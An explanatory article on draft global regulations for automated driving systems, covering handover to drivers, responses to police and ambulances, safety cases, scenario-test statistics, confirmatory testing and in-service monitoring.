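Many of the duties are qualitative, so much depends on a guidance document that explains them without adding obligations. The latest version is dated 18 September 2026 and follows a July meeting in Brussels where experts dealt with nearly 60 change requests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives November 2026 as the date for the forum to consider the guidance and March 2027 for its possible adoption.

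### Handing back the driving

The rules apply to each "feature" of an ADS, meaning one application of the system designed for a particular operational design domain. A car could have one feature for motorways and another for parking. Features are labelled ADSF-1 if they rely on a fallback user and ADSF-2 if they do not.

While a feature is driving, the car must keep the user informed. Under proposed guidance from the Netherlands, the UK and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, this means continuously displaying what the user needs to know to take over, for example with ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour. A chime at activation would not be enough, because a user who looks up ten minutes later needs to see at once whether the feature is driving.

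Under the rules, the handover is a "deactivation procedure", which either the user or the system can start. The car has to determine whether the user is "suitably engaged". The criteria include touching the steering wheel and looking at the part of the scene that matters for driving.

The wording on gaze changed shortly before the vote. An earlier draft required the user to look at "a" driving task relevant area, and the final draft says "the" driving task relevant area. The accompanying guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, divides this area into zones: the windscreen, side windows, three mirrors and instrument display. A glance at the speedometer might have been enough under the old wording, but under the new wording the user may need to look at one zone or several, depending on the feature and the situation. The woman approaching the roadworks on the motorway would need to check the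 road ahead and at least one mirror before changing lanes. The new wording is better, but the manufacturer and the assessor still have to agree on which zones count.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed further changes for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. The table lists the main ones, based on summaries by GlobalAutoRegs. The last column describes how a tester could use them.

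| Subject | Proposed change | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the handover | An advance notice to the user does not count as the start | Takeover time, measured from the same signal in every car |
| Warnings | A visual signal plus sound or vibration until the handover ends, and stronger signals if the user does not respond | Whether each stage appears |
| Transfer of control | The car gives up control gradually and may take it back if the vehicle becomes unsafe | Speed and path while both are in control |
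| User not engaged in time | In a handover started by the system, the car ends the procedure and brings itself to a safer state | Whether it stops, and where |
| Films and games provided by the car | They stop when the handover starts | Whether the screen changes |
| Suitable engagement | The user is in a position to operate the controls and has responded appropriately | Whether holding the wheel with a seat fully reclined still counts |

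The first proposal matters for testing because the adopted text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Suppose a car announces that its motorway feature will soon end, issues a firm request 12 seconds later, and the driver takes over 3 seconds after that. One laboratory could report a takeover time of 15 seconds and another 3 seconds.

A gradual transfer of control would help a driver who takes the wheel 60 metres from a blocked lane, because the car could keep braking until she brakes herself. It also creates a new risk, because the driver and the automated system both control the car for a second or two, and she may not know how much of the braking she is doing. Tests of this proposal would need ordinary drivers as well as instruments.

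UN Regulation 157 sets fixed times for the stronger warning and for the earliest stop. The proposals would restore the escalating warning but let the manufacturer decide the timing, requiring only that the warning escalate after an "expected time". An authority could reasonably ask for evidence that this time also suits drivers who are slow to respond.

### Pedestrians, animals and police officers

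An annex to the rules lists ways in which pedestrians, cyclists and animals may behave, but the definition of "other road user" does not include animals. The organisation Sentient Futures asked the experts to add them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts wondered whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question until after the vote. A size limit would exclude insects, but a dog or a horse on the road can endanger people as well as itself.

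Another duty is to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. The UK proposed guidance clarifying that ordinary interactions are acceptable even if other road users have to adjust their speed, as they do when a car joins a motorway. Without this guidance, a manufacturer might design a car that waits for an empty road.

An ADS must also have a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents, such as police officers. Examples in the proposed guidance include orders to pull over, give way, avoid a road or not overtake. Instructions may come through lights, a siren, a loudspeaker or a written sign.

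The ADS does not have to carry out every instruction itself. A Level 3 car may hand over to its fallback user, and a driverless vehicle may use remote staff or let the officer drive it. These options are practical but take time. A car that keeps driving at 50 km/h during a 10-second handover travels 139 metres, which could take it well past the officer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal that the car must manage its response appropriately during the handover. A tester should therefore check whether the car slows down or stops for the officer before the handover is complete.

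Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* is stricter about ambulances and other priority vehicles. It makes the ADS itself always responsible for detecting and responding to them, and deletes remote intervention from the examples. This makes sense because an ambulance may arrive before a remote worker answers. But Waymo's school bus fault arose because its cars gave too much weight to clearing the way for priority vehicles, so a good test would put an ambulance behind the taxi and an officer in front with a raised hand.

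The working group listed external displays and remote assistance among the subjects the original texts do not address. Japan has proposed a lamp at the front and rear to show that an ADS is driving. It would shine steadily and switch off when the indicator on the same side is on. In surveys in Japan, the UK, the US and Germany, about 70% of respondents wanted some external way to tell automated from manual driving. The lamp could stop a pedestrian from relying on a glance from someone who isn't driving, but it would not show whether the car is about to stop.

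The UK has suggested considering rules on what the ADS must do when expected remote help does not arrive. Such a rule would apply to the taxi that loses its connection in a tunnel.

### One condition, from the street to the safety case

To show that a vehicle is safe across its operational design domain, the manufacturer has to connect each condition to the behaviour it requires, and then to scenarios, tests and evidence. In the following example, a driverless taxi company includes city junctions on rainy nights in its operational design domain. The values are illustrative.

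| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions | City junctions at night, with rain of up to 5 mm an hour; top speed 40 km/h when dry and 30 km/h in rain |
| Required behaviour | Stop for an officer's raised hand, even at a green light |
| Functional scenario | "On a rainy night, an officer in the middle of a junction stops the taxi's lane while the lights are green" |
| Ranges for the logical scenario | Rain from 0 to 5 mm an hour, officer 0 to 6 m from the centre of the junction, reflective or dark jacket, up to four oncoming cars with headlights on |
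| Test environments | Simulation for combinations of these values, a track with artificial rain for the cameras, and public roads for the signals that real officers use |
| Evidence | The distance at which the taxi recognised the signal, where it stopped, and every failure with its cause |

The conditions cannot be a simple list, because the taxi's speed limit has to depend on the weather. With a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², the taxi needs about 36 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 22 metres from 30 km/h. If it can recognise the officer's signal on camera from 45 metres on a dry night but only 25 metres in rain, it can stop gently in time from 30 km/h in either case, but from 40 km/h only when it is dry. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposed in its guidance that such dependencies between the values of different conditions be specified.

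The safety case then needs an argument as well as test results. The company might claim that the taxi obeys officers at every junction in its domain. To support this, the company must show that the taxi detects the officer, reads the signal correctly and stops in the right place. It must also state its assumptions. If all the test officers wore reflective jackets, the evidence does not cover an officer in a dark coat.

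A late change to the global text, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document each simulation system's purpose and identify its limitations. Suppose the company's simulator does not reproduce headlights reflected in a wet road. Its results can support a claim about where the taxi stops once it has recognised the signal, but evidence that it recognises the signal has to come from track tests.

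Coverage is harder to prove than any single result. The European Commission proposed judging it by the operating environment, the vehicle's abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules together, and acknowledged that none of these is enough alone. The taxi company could test every kind of rain and junction but include only one of an officer's signals, the raised hand. The environment would look fully covered, although nobody had checked whether the taxi moves off when the officer waves it on.

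### What passed scenarios imply about crashes

Passed scenario tests can put a limit on crash risk only when combined with traffic data on how often vehicles meet each kind of situation. The expected number of crashes in a given kind of situation is the number of times vehicles meet it multiplied by the share of those encounters that end in a crash. The tests provide evidence only about that share.

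If a system completes *n* randomly chosen runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical system that has passed every run, and treats each failure as a crash.

| Situation | How often a vehicle meets it | Runs passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Crashes this allows per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
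| Officer directs traffic | Every 5,000 km | 300 | 1% | 2 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | Every 500 km | 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | Every 20 km | 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| Something that is not on the list | Every 10,000 km | 0 | 100% | 100 |

After 33,300 passes, there could still be up to 9 crashes per million kilometres in the three tested situations and up to 100 in the untested one (last row). The real figure for the untested situation could be close to zero, since a system may cope well with a surprise, but the passes set no limit on it. Another 30,000 cut-in tests would lower the upper limit on the total by less than 3 crashes per million kilometres, so the testers should look for missing situations instead.

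The limits in the first three rows also depend on testers drawing the values for each run at random, in roughly the proportions that vehicles meet on the road. Repeating one concrete scenario 300 times provides evidence about that scenario only. If testers choose the hardest cases instead, the limits hold only if the remaining cases are easier.

Simulation adds another uncertainty. Suppose one real cut-in in 1,000 includes something the simulator cannot reproduce, such as glare from a tanker's polished side. The tests provide no evidence about those encounters, and the system could fail in all of them, so the highest plausible failure rate for cut-ins rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. The highest plausible number of crashes per million kilometres rises from 5 to 55. More runs in the same simulator would barely lower either figure.

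### Confirmatory tests

The manufacturer produces most of the evidence, and the authority or its test organisation checks it with confirmatory tests. Assessors choose scenarios based on the feature, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. Guidance proposed by the European Commission allows tests inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. For the rainy junction, an assessor could increase the rain beyond 5 mm an hour and check whether the taxi detects that it has reached its limit.

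Confirmatory tests are better at showing that a safety case is wrong than at measuring risk. If the system fails 5% of the scenarios that the manufacturer claims it passes, 60 random tests have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails one in 1,000, the chance is only 6%. A failure in a small sample should count heavily against the whole case, because it suggests that the manufacturer's testing missed something common.

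Assessors may also use simulation. This is efficient, but if they use the manufacturer's own simulator, their tests will miss whatever it fails to model. They should run at least some of the same scenarios on a track to see whether the results agree.

If a vehicle crashes during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, SAE International's proposed guidance requires an analysis of the root cause. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the cause. This could be difficult for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan has warned that with such systems it is hard to see how a decision came about, reproduce it or find the cause of a crash. It has asked for a discussion of whether these systems need their own requirements.

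Handover tests need human participants as well as vehicles, and here the guidance improves on UN Regulation 157, which does not require a sample of ordinary drivers. The European Commission proposed that participants should reflect the people expected to use the system and not all be engineers. But on the same day it also proposed removing references to user numbers and sample-size statistics from the explanation of what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

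The two proposals are compatible, because the first still encourages manufacturers to explain with calculations how they chose the number of participants. But because this is only encouraged, a manufacturer could still test only 20 drivers, which is too few to rule out a high failure rate, so an authority should ask for the calculation every time.

### Monitoring after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report certain events, including those above a set threshold of severity. The monitoring data can fill in the last row of the crash table. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would meet the untested situation about 20 times a day, so the manufacturer could find within a week a weakness it had missed in years of test planning. However, pedestrians and passengers would be exposed to that weakness before the manufacturer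 found it.

The reporting threshold determines which events the authority learns about. Some thresholds use the triggers of event data recorders, which are designed to save data around a crash. Manufacturers and suppliers have objected that one trigger for heavy vehicles, sudden deceleration, is too sensitive to be a reliable sign of a crash. For example, a lorry braking hard for a fox would set it off. Crash sensors also do not register a car that drives past a school bus without touching anyone.

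Monitoring therefore also needs measures of danger before a crash. The European Commission presented research on such measures, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary people's driving. For a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and time to collision would do so 83.2% of the time.

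That is a good result for comparing fleets or software versions, but a poor basis for investigating single events. Suppose an alarm based on such an indicator catches 80% of crashes but also goes off in 20% of normal stretches of driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, there are about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it catches. A manufacturer would learn more from a sudden rise in alarms after an update than from any single alarm. The research also used human drivers, and the same following distance may carry a different risk for an ADS.

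The guidance covers vehicles that fail to reach a safe state in the way the safety case describes. The experts postponed the question of what to report when a vehicle stops as designed but in a place that may have contributed to a collision. This second case matters more to a driver behind a car that has stopped in a motorway lane.

### Fixed limits or judgement

Supporters of the new approach argue that no fixed list of scenarios can cover open traffic, and the untested row in the crash table supports them. Manufacturers can also tune a vehicle to a published list. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's reading of the draft, describes the safety case as an alternative to a single clear performance limit. The world carmakers' association welcomed the result because it works both in countries that approve vehicles before sale and in those that don't.

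Critics reply that qualitative duties allow uneven judgement, and the drafting papers contain good evidence for this. The rules require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no method is considered better than another by default.

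After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo compared its car with a driver already travelling at the same speed. Under the guidance, a safety case could use either that driver or one who slows down beside a school, and the two comparisons could give opposite results.

Uneven judgement is a bigger problem because members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the least demanding authority and then sell the vehicle in countries whose own experts would have rejected it. Regulation 185 requires authorities that grant approvals to be competent. When Switzerland asked whether this also applies to authorities that receive approvals from other countries, the UK's representative said it does not.

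The UK has also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. When a requirement has no assessment provision, one authority may check it thoroughly and another may not check it at all. The UK asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Aligning it would be safest for road users, since removing it would leave even more to each authority's discretion.

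The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers manage their AI through an audited company process, which would remove the need to test the AI in each product or seek new approval when a model changes. The lack of a safety department in Uber's test division showed that good processes matter. But the school bus fault came from a change to Waymo's software, so an authority that relies on the company's process would at least need to see the results of scenario tests rerun after such a change.

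On balance, the safety case is the right main instrument for open traffic, but it should not replace fixed limits where everybody agrees on the correct behaviour. For example, a vehicle should never pass a school bus with its stop arm out, and manufacturers don't need the freedom to argue otherwise. Handover warnings should likewise have to reach a driver who isn't looking at the dashboard. China's more detailed national standards and the October proposals on warnings both move towards such limits.

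The forum's experts have until January 2029 to draft changes, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that they expect at least two rounds of amendments. A separate workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets authorities compare how they interpret the rules. The workshop would be most useful if several authorities assessed the same safety case independently and then compared their decisions.
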